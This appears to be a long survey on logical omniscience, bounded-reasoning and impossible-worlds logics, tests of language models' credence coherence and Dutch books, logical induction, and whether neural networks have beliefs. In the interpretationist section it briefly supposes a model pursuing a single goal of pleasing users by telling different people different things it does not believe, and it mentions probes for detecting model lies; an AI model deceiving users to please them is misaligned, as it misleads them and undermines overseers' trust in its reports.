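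In *Logical Omniscience via Proof Complexity* (2006), Sergei Artemov and Roman Kuznets proposed a test for logical omniscience based on proof length. A logic avoids omniscience if, for every valid statement "the agent knows φ", there is a proof of φ whose length is bounded by a fixed polynomial in the length of the statement. In the standard model, "the agent knows φ" is valid for every logical truth φ and is only slightly longer than φ, so the model passes only if every logical truth has a proof that short. Most computer scientists doubt this, but a proof that no system has such short proofs for all logical truths would also show that P and NP differ, which is still an open problem.

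Artemov and Kuznets favour logics where the statement also spells out the agent's reasons for φ. If the only available reasons are long, the statement is long too, and the logic can pass the test. This stops a modeller from ascribing a difficult theorem to an agent without giving the agent's reasons, but it measures only the length of a proof, not the work of finding it. For example, if a number is the product of two 500-digit primes, those primes are a short proof that it has 500-digit factors, but an agent may have no practical way to find them.

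### Budgets for other things

*Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) limits how deeply an agent can reason about other minds, instead of limiting inference. "It is raining" has depth 0, "Ann knows that it is raining" has depth 1, and "Bob knows that Ann knows that it is raining" has depth 2. An agent knows a sentence exactly when it is no deeper than she can manage and is true in every world she considers possible.

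Arthaud and Rinard apply this to the muddy children puzzle. If k children are muddy, a child can solve the puzzle only if she can reason to a depth of at least k − 1 and knows that she can. Announcements use up depth in this model, and "nobody knows yet whether she is muddy" has depth 1, so each round of "no" reduces the children's remaining depth by 1.

This is a more believable account of six-year-olds than perfect reasoning, but it does not help with the museum example or the 2,491 example. No sentence in those examples is about what anybody knows, so they all have depth 0. Within her depth, the agent still knows every logical truth and every consequence of what she knows.

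*Dynamic Epistemic Logic of Resource Bounded Information Mining Agents* (Dolgorukov, Galimullin and Gladyshev, 2024) models agents who reason perfectly but must pay for information. In its example, no single country can afford the telescope that would settle a question about the universe, but two can share the cost. Such an agent would know at once that 2,491 is composite, however little money it had.

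### Believing more with each step

Duc's own proposal is to describe what an agent would know after some thought. He writes about knowledge but thinks that his main arguments also apply to belief. Let ⟨F⟩B φ mean that the agent believes φ after some course of thought. In place of closure under believed implication, Duc has this axiom:

B φ ∧ B(φ→ψ) → ⟨F⟩B ψ

Someone who believes a conditional and its "if" part can come to believe its "then" part by thinking. Her beliefs at any one moment need not be closed under any nontrivial inference rule, but with enough thought she can come to believe any truth of propositional logic.

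She can only do this if she still has her premises when she needs them, so Duc adds an axiom that an agent keeps what it knows while it reasons. He exempts sentences about what the agent does not know, because reasoning can make these false. For example, the woman does not yet know that the museum is closed, but she may know it after a moment's thought.

Duc left out how long the thinking takes because he held that usually only the result matters, so his logic treats the two easy steps in the museum case like a thousand-line proof. Rasmussen (2015), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, argued that many earlier repairs had failed because they did not properly separate knowledge from reasoning. Rasmussen, who also publishes as Mattias Skipper, then worked with Bjerring on a model that counts the steps of reasoning.

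Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, use impossible worlds with arbitrary lists of sentences, as Rantala did. Because these worlds can leave sentences undecided, Bjerring's theorem about maximal worlds does not apply to them. The paper adds an operator ⟨n⟩, which means "after some n steps of reasoning". To evaluate ⟨n⟩B φ, the modeller replaces each impossible world that the agent considers possible with one whose list keeps all the old sentences and may add only sentences that follow from them within n steps. Possible worlds do not change. ⟨n⟩B φ is true if the modeller can choose the replacements so that φ is true in every resulting world.

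The museum model has one possible world, where A, B and C are all true, and one impossible world i, whose list contains A, B and A→(B→C). Suppose modus ponens is the only rule.

| Budget | Longest list that can replace i | Can she come to believe B→C? | Can she come to believe C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, A→(B→C) | no | no |
| 1 | the same, with B→C | yes | no |
| 2 | the same, with B→C and C | yes | yes |

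In all three rows, B C is false, because she has not drawn the conclusion yet. The budget only determines whether she could. If a friend asks her whether the museum is closed, the question may prompt her to take the two steps and say yes, though she did not believe it before. Bjerring and Skipper think that this ability makes a reasoner competent. They also prove that the numbers of steps add up. For example, if an agent can reach φ in one step and φ→ψ in two, she can reach ψ in four, because combining them takes one more step.

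They use a simple machine to argue against Jago's view that no particular oversight is ever definite. The machine believes only p₁, p₁→p₂, p₂→p₃ and so on, and can apply modus ponens only once. It definitely does not believe p₂, although p₂ is one easy step away and the machine can answer "yes" when asked whether p₂ is true. This seems a good counterexample, because nothing about the machine is vague and ⟨1⟩B p₂ describes exactly what it can do.

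The budget applies to each world separately, however, so the operator allows more beliefs than it seems to. Suppose the museum closes on Mondays and Tuesdays, and the woman knows that today is one of those days but not which. She considers two impossible worlds possible. Both contain "if it is Monday, the museum is closed" and "if it is Tuesday, the museum is closed", but one also contains "it is Monday" and the other "it is Tuesday". In each world, one use of modus ponens gives "the museum is closed". She can therefore reach that belief with a budget of 1, although she could not derive it from her existing beliefs with a single use of modus ponens.

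A budget of 1 would still be enough if she were choosing between a thousand possibilities instead of two. The modeller can prevent this by adding a world whose list does not settle which day it is, but he doesn't have to. Belief levels have the opposite bias, since going through cases raises the level a belief requires, but following a long chain of conditionals does not.

In Bjerring and Skipper's model, every step takes the same effort, and taking one step leaves the agent with no less energy for the next. In *The Logic of Fast and Slow Thinking* (Solaki, Berto and Smets 2019), each rule uses up its own amount of the agent's remaining resources. The paper borrows from psychology the distinction between fast thinking, which takes in new information automatically and uses no resources, and slow thinking, which applies rules one at a time. In one example, an agent has 5 units of time and 10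 of memory, and believes ¬¬φ and φ→ψ.

| Step | Cost in time and memory | Time left | Memory left |
|---|---|---|---|
| From ¬¬φ to φ | 3 and 1 | 2 | 9 |
| From φ and φ→ψ to ψ | 2 and 2 | 0 | 7 |
| From φ and ψ to φ∧ψ | 2 and 2 | she cannot afford it | |

She ends up believing φ and believing ψ but not φ∧ψ, because she has run out of time.

Reasoning can also remove worlds in this model. No impossible world may list both a sentence and its negation, so the agent can discard a world if a reasoning step would produce such a pair. Suppose a world lists "2,491 is prime", "47 × 53 = 2,491" and "if 47 × 53 = 2,491, then 2,491 is not prime". A single use of modus ponens gives "2,491 is not prime", which contradicts the first sentence. This preserves Hintikka's idea that learning means ruling out alternatives.

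Solaki and colleagues (2019) leave it to experiments to measure how much effort each inference takes. Psychologists have found, for instance, that people have more trouble with modus tollens (from φ→ψ and ¬ψ to ¬φ) than with modus ponens, and Solaki (2022), in *The Effort of Reasoning*, developed a further logic in line with such findings. Solaki and colleagues also conclude from their model that an agent ought, other things being equal, to reason as far as her time, memory and computing power allow, and that nobody can fairly ask for more. Someone crossing a busy street, for example, need not stop to finish a deduction.

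### Who chooses the rules and the budget?

So far, the modeller has chosen both the rules and the budget. Bjerring and Skipper deliberately leave them open so that others can set them for different agents. But if nothing else constrains the choice, a modeller can pick whatever rules and budget fit the beliefs he has already observed, and the resulting model explains no more than one with freely chosen impossible worlds.

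Another complaint is that these models only shrink the area in which the agent is omniscient. This is true of Konolige's agents, who believe everything they can derive with their rules, and of belief levels, where the conclusion of a thousand-link chain can be a level-0 belief. Step-counting models avoid the problem for belief, because they don't have to close beliefs under any rule, but they still have it for the ability to form beliefs. ⟨n⟩B φ is true if some sequence of n steps leads to φ, so the model treats the agent as able to choose the best sequence.

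If one division counts as one step, for example, an agent can discover that 2,491 is composite in a single step, because she could start by dividing by 47. The algorithm that tries the primes in order needs fifteen steps. Similarly, an agent with 10,000 stored sentences has nearly 50 million pairs to choose from when she looks for two premises to combine, but step counting counts only the step that combines them. Step counting therefore suits the woman on her way to the museum, who has just three premises to think about, but a knowledge algorithm is the better model for a reasoner who has to search.

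The complaint that budgets are arbitrary is weaker for machines than for people. A neural network has a fixed number of layers, and a modeller can count the words in a chain of thought, so he can set both limits before seeing any answers. However, a layer does not correspond to one use of modus ponens, so these limits do not convert directly into numbers of inferences, and researchers have to measure which conclusions a network reaches within them.

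Choosing the algorithm is harder. To detect lies, a researcher needs a knowledge algorithm that does not simply repeat the language model's answers, such as a probe that reads the network's activations. A copy of the model would simulate it perfectly, but if the copy were the knowledge algorithm, the model would believe φ exactly when it answers "yes" to φ. It could then never say "yes" to something it did not believe, so one kind of lie would be impossible by definition.

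He also has to state the budget whenever he ascribes a belief. The language model, for example, calls 2,491 prime until it writes out the divisions. If the budget includes a chain of thought, the model believes that the number is composite. If the budget doesn't include one, the model may have no such belief, and in that case its first answer did not contradict anything it believed at the time.

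## What each model can express, for full belief and for degrees of belief

Suppose a language model says that 2,491 is prime, says a minute later that it is composite, and correctly answers every question about museum opening hours. Several of the formal models described so far could represent its beliefs. Halpern and Pucella compared four of them: a plain list of what the agent believes, an awareness set, a set of worlds that may include impossible ones, and a knowledge algorithm. They found that the four are equally expressive until the modeller adds certain constraints, and that they differ more when beliefs come in degrees.

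### Four ways to represent any set of beliefs

Halpern and Pucella begin with a theorem they credit to Heinrich Wansing and to Fagin and colleagues. Let F be any finite set of sentences and G any consistent description of the facts. Then each of the four kinds of model includes one where G is true and the agent believes exactly the sentences in F.

The proof needs only a line for each kind. All four models contain one possible world, where G is true. The rest is as follows:

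| Kind of model | Worlds the agent considers possible | What the modeller adds |
|---|---|---|
| List of beliefs | none | a list containing exactly the sentences in F |
| Awareness | none | an awareness set containing exactly the sentences in F |
| Impossible worlds | one impossible world | a list for that world containing exactly the sentences in F |
| Knowledge algorithm | none | an algorithm that answers "Yes" to the sentences in F and to no others |

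The awareness row uses the earlier construction with an empty W′, and the impossible-worlds row uses the single open world from Jago's argument. All four constructions work if F contains "2,491 is prime", "2,491 is composite" and "the museum closes on Mondays".

The first three also work when F is infinite, but the algorithm works only if a computer could decide which sentences belong to F. This slightly favours algorithms as models of machines, since only they exclude sets of beliefs that no machine could compute.

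With this much freedom, no principle about belief holds in general. Halpern and Pucella prove that the only logical truths are those of ordinary propositional logic, with each sentence of the form B φ treated as atomic. "She believes p or she does not believe p" is still a logical truth, but no logical truth connects believing p∧q with believing p. Even the axioms about self-knowledge fail. If F is empty, the agent does not believe p, but she also does not believe that she does not believe it.

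Without added constraints, these models predict nothing about what an agent believes. A researcher who has established that a language model believes p and believes q cannot use them to infer whether it believes p∧q. Some awareness model, for example, will always reproduce every answer a language model has given, so finding one that does is not evidence for awareness models. Any predictions have to come from constraints that the modeller fixes in advance, such as a vocabulary, a set of inference rules or a reasoning budget.

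### Agents who must leave some world open

The awareness construction leaves W′ empty. If the modeller requires W′ to contain at least one world, the agent can no longer explicitly believe both p and ¬p, or the single sentence p∧¬p. An impossible-worlds model still allows these beliefs, but only if every world in W′ is impossible.

| Kind of model | Condition on W′ | Can she believe both p and ¬p? |
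|---|---|---|
| List, or knowledge algorithm | any | yes |
| Awareness | may be empty | yes |
| Awareness | at least one world | no |
| Impossible worlds | at least one world of either kind | yes |
| Impossible worlds | at least one possible world | no |

Halpern and Pucella work out exactly which sets of beliefs the stricter conditions exclude. Apart from plain contradictions, these sets involve beliefs about one's own beliefs. For example, an agent cannot believe "I believe that it is raining, but it isn't". If she did, the sentence would be true in some possible world that she considers possible. She would believe in that world that it is raining, so it would be raining in every world she considers possible, including that one. But it would also not be raining there, because the whole sentence is true there.

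The awareness model is more flexible on one point, since it allows an agent to be wrong about what she believes. It can do this because the awareness set can vary from world to world. An impossible-worlds model rules out this kind of error if W′ includes a possible world. Suppose the agent believes that she believes p. Then "she believes p" is true in that possible world, where the usual rule for belief applies, so p is true throughout W′ and she does believe it. People are sometimes wrong about what they believe, and a language model's reports about itself could be wrong in the same way.

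The two kinds of model agree again for knowledge in the strict sense, where the actual world must be among those the agent considers possible. Both then add only one principle to propositional logic, that whatever the agent knows is true.

### Credences as weights on worlds

The standard way to add credences (degrees of belief from 0 to 1) to a model is to give each world in W′ a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The agent's credence in φ, written Cr(φ), is the total weight of the worlds where φ is true. Because the weights must add up to 1, W′ can no longer be empty.

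If all the worlds are possible, credences obey the axioms of probability:

- Cr(φ) = 1 if φ is a logical truth.
- Cr(¬φ) = 1 − Cr(φ).
- Cr(φ∧ψ) + Cr(φ∧¬ψ) = Cr(φ).

Defining credences over possible worlds brings back logical omniscience in another form. Logically equivalent sentences are true in the same worlds, so they get the same credence, whether or not the agent has noticed the equivalence. If arithmetic holds in every possible world, the agent's credence that 2,491 is composite is 1 before she has tried any division.

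Halpern and Pucella prove that all of these axioms still hold in awareness models. An awareness set filters which sentences the agent explicitly believes, but it doesn't change the weights. If φ and ψ are equivalent, the agent may fail to believe that her credences in them are equal, because her awareness set may not include that equation. But the credences are still equal, and she can never believe that they differ.

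In impossible-worlds models, by contrast, the only condition on credences is that each lies between 0 and 1. Suppose somebody has a credence of 0.7 in p and 0.5 in ¬p. These add up to 1.2, so no set of possible worlds can represent them. Three worlds with arbitrary lists can:

| Weight | Is p true? | Is ¬p true? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | yes | yes |
| 0.2 | yes | no |
| 0.3 | no | no |

The degree of belief in p is 0.7, the total weight of the first two rows, and the degree of belief in ¬p is 0.5, the weight of the first row. All the weights add up to 1, as always, but the combinations of sentences true in the worlds are unusual.

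The same method works for any finite set of credences. We pick a number between 0 and 1 at random and take the world that contains exactly the sentences whose credence is greater than that number. In this example, a number below 0.5 gives the world with both sentences, a number between 0.5 and 0.7 gives the world with p alone, and a higher number gives the world with neither.

Requiring W′ to include a possible world helps with full belief but not with degrees of belief, because that world can have zero weight. Suppose the possible world has zero weight and makes p false, and an additional impossible world, also with zero weight, omits ¬p. The agent then fully believes neither p nor ¬p, but can still have credence 1 in both.

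The credences also don't determine the weights. Another way to get credences of 0.7 in p and 0.5 in ¬p is to put a weight of 0.2 on a world where both are true, 0.5 on a world where only p is true and 0.3 on a world where only ¬p is true. The last two worlds can be possible, so only 0.2 of the weight has to go to an impossible one. In general, the smallest weight that must go to impossible worlds is the distance between 1 and the sum of the two credences. So if a language model's credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1.2 or 0.8 in an experiment, at least a fifth of the weight has to go to impossible worlds.

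Credences can add up correctly and still require a model with impossible worlds. Someone who gives 0.6 to "2,491 is prime" and 0.4 to "2,491 is composite" obeys the rule for negation, but 2,491 is composite, so the model must assign the 0.6 to a world where the arithmetic is wrong. Comparing someone's credences in a claim and its negation therefore measures inconsistency between those credences, and can miss ignorance of logic or mathematics entirely.

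### How far language models' credences break the axioms

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, put 24 pairs of events to four language models, including GPT-4. Half were about the weather, such as "rainy" and "cold" on a random day in England in 2025, and the other half were mostly about politics, economics and technology. For each pair, they asked for the probabilities of A, of B, of "A and B", of "A or B" and of similar combinations. They then combined the answers into sums that the axioms require to be zero, such as this one:

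Cr(A) + Cr(B∧¬A) − Cr(A∨B)

None of the four models was perfectly coherent, though in both families the larger model came closer. The errors followed a pattern that psychologists had already found in people. Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms average about zero, sums with one extra plus term are too high, and sums with two extra are too high by about twice as much.

Zhu and Griffiths favour the explanation that the model has coherent underlying credences but gives answers that are pulled towards 0.5, although their data do not rule out random noise as the cause. If each answer is 0.8 times the underlying credence, plus 0.1, the extra 0.1 in each term makes the sum above come to 0.1 instead of 0. Testing only whether the answers for a claim and its negation add up to 1 would not detect this distortion, because credences of 0.7 and 0.3 become answers of 0.66 and 0.34, which still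 add up to 1.

Negations gave Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, plenty of violations anyway. They built a set of 517 claims of uncertain truth, for instance that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. Each claim came with its negation, a narrower version and a broader version. They tested seven language models on 400 of the claims, or on 100 in the case of GPT-4o, and averaged five answers to each question. These are the results when the models gave a number straight away:

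| Result | GPT-4o | Average of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Credences in a claim and its negation missed 1 by more than 0.10 | 59% | 72% |
| Narrower claim got a lower credence than the original | 66% | 58% |
| Broader claim got a higher credence than the original | 74% | 72% |

So for 59% of the pairs, representing GPT-4o's credences takes a weight of more than 0.1 on impossible worlds. Asking for step-by-step reasoning hardly helped. The figure for GPT-4o fell to 56%, and the average rose slightly. The last two rows make the models look worse than they are, because Freedman and Toni counted equal credences as failures. Giving a claim and a narrower version of it the same credence is usually unreasonable, but it doesn't violate any axiom of probability.

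Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven more recent language models and found that they nearly always passed simple checks, such as whether the credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1. His main test was harder. In one kind of problem, Potash gives a language model the track record of a news source and the source's report on some claim X. In separate conversations, he asks for the probability of X, the probability that the source is careful, and the probability of X if the source is careful and if it is careless. If the source is careful with probability 0.6, and X has a probability of 0.9 in that case and 0.4 otherwise, the probability of X should be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70.

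The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the figure implied by their other answers by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Other models did worse, mainly when the problem used words like "usually" instead of numbers or when X combined several smaller claims. Some of their error came from instability. For example, GLM 5.3 gave different answers when questions were reworded, and its errors mostly scattered around zero. Gemini 3.8 Flash was often wrong in the same direction on a given problem however Potash phrased it. A modeller could represent GLM's errors with worlds that vary from one occasion to the next, but would need impossible worlds that stay in W′ to represent Gemini's.

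Potash found no relation between longer reasoning and greater coherence. The two most coherent models used about 400 to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per answer, while three less coherent ones used between 4,400 and 7,200. Across rewordings of the same problem, a model's longer reasoning was no more coherent than its shorter reasoning. These errors therefore seem to have a cause other than too small a reasoning budget, though the budget presumably matters for finding the factors of 2,491.

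### Bets that lose whatever happens

Bets can test many credences together. Each credence is treated as a price, so somebody with a credence of 0.7 in p will pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if p is true. If she also has a credence of 0.5 in ¬p, she will pay $1.20 for two tickets, exactly one of which pays out, and lose 20 cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that a finite set of credences obeys the probability axioms exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

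In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee against each of fifteen language models. The models saw 60 days of returns for a stock, then estimated the probabilities of 14 events concerning the next day's return, each in a separate conversation. In one bad case, a model gave 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to "a small fall or a small rise", which should have been 0.7833, the sum of the first two. If each ticket pays $1 when its event happens, a bettor who buys tickets on the first two events and sells one on the third at the model's prices makes a little over 3 cents however the stock moves, or about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

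Average profits ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, although the more coherent models were generally also more accurate. Irrelevant remarks, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Randomness was not the main cause, since 95% of its answers were identical on all five attempts.

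When the same language model received all 14 questions in a single prompt, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero. This looks like what Hoek's theory of question-relative belief would predict: the model can make its answers consistent with each other when it faces the combined question, but not when it faces the parts one at a time. Andrews and Sarkar suggest that training could encourage models to think about related events before answering about one of them.

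*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a language model's answers should agree across separate conversations, even though the model can't see its other answers, because the questions concern the same possibilities and a bettor can spread a Dutch book over several conversations. This seems right if the aim is to judge the model as a source of advice. But incoherent answers don't show that the model's beliefs are incoherent, because, as the same paper points out, the answers may report those beliefs inaccurately. Role-play is a fair exception. Andrews suggests in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) that researchers should test coherence within one role, since it isn't clear that answers given in different roles ought to agree.

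Some evidence suggests that a more orderly state underlies the answers. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reconstructs the most capable models' behaviour across 16 prompts from a single hidden state. By contrast, *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a probe to read credences from activations instead of answers, and finds that at most 0.206% of the pairs of statements it examines satisfy all of its coherence conditions. But its tolerance for error was one part in a hundred million, and the probe itself can introduce errors, so the failure rate of nearly 100% is weak evidence of how serious the incoherence is.

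Good calibration would not guarantee that degrees of belief are logically consistent either. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the claims to which she gives 0.7 turn out true. According to *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, language models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two related questions 31% of the time, and common methods for improving calibration left such violations unchanged.

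All of these tests compare credences held on the same information. The standard theory also requires an agent to update its credences by Bayes' theorem when it gets new evidence. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured how far language models depart from that rule under several methods of taking in evidence. Some methods came close to it, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often gave better results on the final task, which Chen, Jörke and colleagues take as a sign that the models' assumptions about the world were wrong. Exact updating from bad assumptions can give worse results than a good rule of thumb, so incoherence isn't always the most important fault to fix.

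### Prices for sentences that nobody has proved

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) develops a rival to the impossible-worlds approach, which requires almost nothing of a reasoner. Because the probability axioms require too much of a limited reasoner, logical induction lets credences break them for a while but constrains how those credences change over time.

One of their examples is the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the laws of arithmetic, so an agent who obeys the probability axioms must be as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. A real reasoner who has not calculated the digit would do better to give the claim a credence of about 0.1.

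In the theory of logical induction, a reasoner assigns a credence to every sentence of a formal language and revises these credences each day, while a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences. The reasoner's credence in φ is the price at which anyone may buy or sell a share worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader with limited possible losses can make unlimited profits from these prices using a strategy computable in polynomial time.

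Suppose she keeps pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents as n grows. A trader can sell her one share for each new digit. He receives 30 cents every time and pays out $1 about one time in ten, so he makes about 20 cents per share on average, and his profits grow without limit. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep pricing the shares at 30 cents. If no quick method predicts the digits, her price must settle at about 10 cents.

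Traders also enforce the rule for negation. If she prices φ at 40 cents and ¬φ at 50, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and hold shares worth exactly $1 together, even if nobody ever proves either sentence. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that this works because the theory values shares using "propositionally consistent worlds", which obey the logic of "not", "and" and "if" but not necessarily the rest of mathematics. In such a world, 2,491 can be prime until the theorem prover has settled whether it is, so some of these are impossible worlds, though fairly well-behaved ones.

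Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the logical induction criterion. They prove that a logical inductor's credences obey the probability axioms in the limit, and that it learns many patterns long before the theorem prover confirms them. For example, it can learn that a certain program never gives two different outputs for the same input. It then gives "the output is 0" and "the output is 1" credences that add up to at most 1, without having run the program.

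Logical induction describes learning better than a fixed set of impossible worlds does, because it explains why a sensible reasoner's credences should improve. But the criterion forbids only unlimited profits, and a mistake that lasts a finite number of days can lose only a finite amount. A logical inductor could therefore be 99% sure that 2,491 is prime for the first million days. Garrabrant and colleagues say their algorithm is impractical because it uses resources inefficiently, does not choose what to think about, and has only poor guarantees of how soon its credences become good.

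For the same reason, collecting a language model's answers cannot show that it violates the criterion, since any finite number of answers is compatible with good behaviour later. The guaranteed profit that Andrews and Sarkar measure is related to the criterion and easier to use. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) also proposes bounded Dutch books as a training objective for language models.

Logical induction suggests a fair standard for such tests: a limited reasoner only has to avoid being exploited by traders who are also limited. If a language model gives a credence of 0.5 to the claim that the smallest factor of a certain thousand-digit number ends in 7, a trader who can't factor the number can't exploit the mistake. But anyone with a pocket calculator can see that 0.4000 and 0.3833 don't add up to 0.8167. The incoherence that Andrews and Sarkar found is therefore a failure even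 by this standard.

### Choosing a model by the cause of the failure

In the simplest setting, all four kinds of model can represent the same beliefs, so Halpern and Pucella advise choosing between them based on why the agent falls short of omniscience. The modeller has to explain where the list, the awareness set or the algorithm comes from, or what the impossible worlds are, and the best choice is the kind of model for which there is a good explanation.

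If the agent lacks a concept, they recommend the vocabulary version of the awareness model. Economists usually model unawareness this way, and it takes no more work than a standard model. However, it describes the agent from outside, because it includes worlds where p is true even if she has never heard of p and so can't contemplate them. Impossible worlds that are silent about p better represent how things look to her.

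If the reasoner lacks time or computing power and the modeller knows what procedure she uses, a knowledge algorithm is the natural choice. Halpern and Pucella's example is Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao's standard model of an attacker on a computer network. The attacker can take apart the messages he intercepts and decrypt any he has the key to, but he cannot break the encryption. An algorithm that searches for everything he can obtain by these steps determines exactly which messages he knows.

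Sometimes the modeller doesn't know what procedure the reasoner uses. For example, Alice may want to reason about the risk that Eve has decrypted a message, without knowing how Eve would do it. She can use an awareness model in which Eve is aware of the message's content in some worlds and not in others, and give each group of worlds a probability.

Impossible worlds suit an agent whose picture of the situation is mistaken or incomplete. Someone who wonders whether a number is prime is considering two cases, one of them impossible, whereas an awareness model would include only the true case. In a model based on knowledge algorithms, "she knows that it is prime" would be a claim about one particular test for primes.

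Halpern and Pucella also suggest a way to construct the impossible worlds. People usually describe the possibilities they have in mind loosely instead of listing them, and the description includes some that could not occur. A modeller can also start from a loose description, then discard the worlds that fail a simple test. With k numbers to check, there are 2ᵏ ways to label each of them prime or composite, so 2,491 and 2,479 give the four worlds used earlier. A quick test would remove any world where 3 is composite but keep both worlds where 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1 is prime and worlds where it is composite. A larger reasoning budget would mean a stronger test.

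The recipe also works for rules that conflict. In another of their examples, one rule permits female students to play sports and another forbids female faculty members to play. Someone who works out the consequences case by case will include a woman who is both a student and on the faculty, so the rules both permit and forbid her to play. The person who wrote the rules may not have noticed that this case is impossible.

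Following this advice, a researcher would use different formal models for different language model errors. An awareness set suits a word coined after training, and impossible worlds suit a set of instructions with an unnoticed conflict. When a language model misjudges whether 2,491 is prime, a knowledge algorithm would be best if anyone knew how the network tests for primes. Usually nobody does, so the researcher, like Alice, can estimate how often the network gets such numbers right but can't yet derive from its procedure which ones it will get wrong.

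## What would justify attributing beliefs to a neural network

A modeller can describe a thermostat with a set of possible worlds. When the heating is on, the set contains only worlds where the room is cold, so by the rule for belief the thermostat believes that the room is cold. The logic doesn't rule this out, because it describes how beliefs fit together once we assume that a system has them. A researcher who says that a language model believes 2,491 to be prime needs a further reason, since the model might only be producing the word "prime". Philosophers disagree about what would justify the claim.

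### Belief as whatever best predicts behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to explain what it does. Its inner workings matter only through their effects on its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* names Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson as prominent interpretationists. It also quotes Stalnaker, for whom believing P means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. This helps explain why his account has trouble with mathematical beliefs, because if two sentences are true in the same worlds, believing either one means being disposed to act in the same ways.

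*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) summarises an especially direct argument by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that language models have beliefs. They argue that people can reliably tell when somebody has answered a question, and that people find that language models answer questions. Answering is an action that makes sense only if the answerer has beliefs and intentions, so anyone entitled to say that a model answered is entitled to say that it has beliefs and intentions. A sceptic will probably reject the first step, since people also say that a search engine answered their question.

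Coding agents are stronger evidence. They split a task into parts, write a plan, run tests and change the plan when something fails, and it is natural to describe this in terms of what an agent wants and what it believes about the code. But Murray Shanahan and others have pointed out that a small change in a prompt can greatly change a language model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see one set of goals and beliefs behind it. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the approach.

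Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent, so that the agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another agent is writing. Or the model might have a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people without believing all of them. The second reply needs independent evidence for that goal, because otherwise an interpretationist could explain away any inconsistency as a lie.

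### Belief as an internal representation

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up every possible exchange in a huge table. It would pass any test based on conversation alone, but few people would say it believed anything. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske can explain what it lacks, because they hold that believing p requires an internal state that represents p and plays the right part in producing behaviour.

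Millière and Buckner set out two conditions for a state to be a representation. The state must carry information about what it represents, and the system must use that information. It must also be possible for the state to be wrong. Many philosophers explain error in terms of what the state is supposed to do, given the evolution or training that produced it.

Experiments on a small network called Othello-GPT show how researchers test the two conditions. The network was trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, but probes could read the contents of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers altered the activations to flip a square, the network chose moves that would be legal on the altered board, so it both had the information and used it. However, later work found that the network tracks the board with many local rules, some of which conflict,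 instead of one consistent method.

Even a good representation need not be a belief. A novelist represents a murder without believing that it happened, and a language model writing a story presumably does something similar. Representationalists also face instability, because a state that guides behaviour under one prompt but not another hardly plays the role of a belief. Still, Goldstein and Levinstein think the representationalist position is easier to settle than the interpretationist one, since researchers can inspect and alter everything inside a network.

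### The sceptics

Shanahan argues that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts sequences of words. Emily Bender and colleagues made a similar complaint with the phrase "stochastic parrots". Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that what chatbots write is literally meaningless, though meaningful within a kind of make-believe. A fictionalist can still say "it thinks the museum is open" for convenience, just as people talk about what characters in a film think.

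The usual reply to Shanahan is that he confuses what a system was trained for with how it succeeds. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, and keeping track of the truth helped them do that. Likewise, a network that has to predict the next word of a physics textbook may do better if it represents some physics.

Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, give a sceptical argument that this reply does not answer. They grant that a language model represents the world, but argue that a representation is a belief only if being false makes it defective. Someone who falsely believes that she is the head chef of a French restaurant has a defective belief, but nothing is wrong with her merely imagining it. If a model has only learned to predict text, and a false but simple picture of the world helps it predict text better, the picture is not defective. By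 this test, none of that model's representations are beliefs.

Hofweber and colleagues think that rewarding a model for truthful answers in further training gives its internal states the function of being true, and that some of these states may become beliefs. Connecting the model to a camera, or choosing its training text for truthfulness, might have the same effect. They acknowledge a weakness in this argument, since human raters reward what they think is true. Developers also reward other qualities, such as helpfulness and concision, so it is not obvious which states end up with the function of being true.

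In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers avoids part of the dispute by speaking of "quasi-beliefs", which may or may not be beliefs in the full sense. This is sensible for anyone asking whether a logic of belief applies to a network, provided there is some way to test for quasi-beliefs.

### Four standards for a belief-like representation

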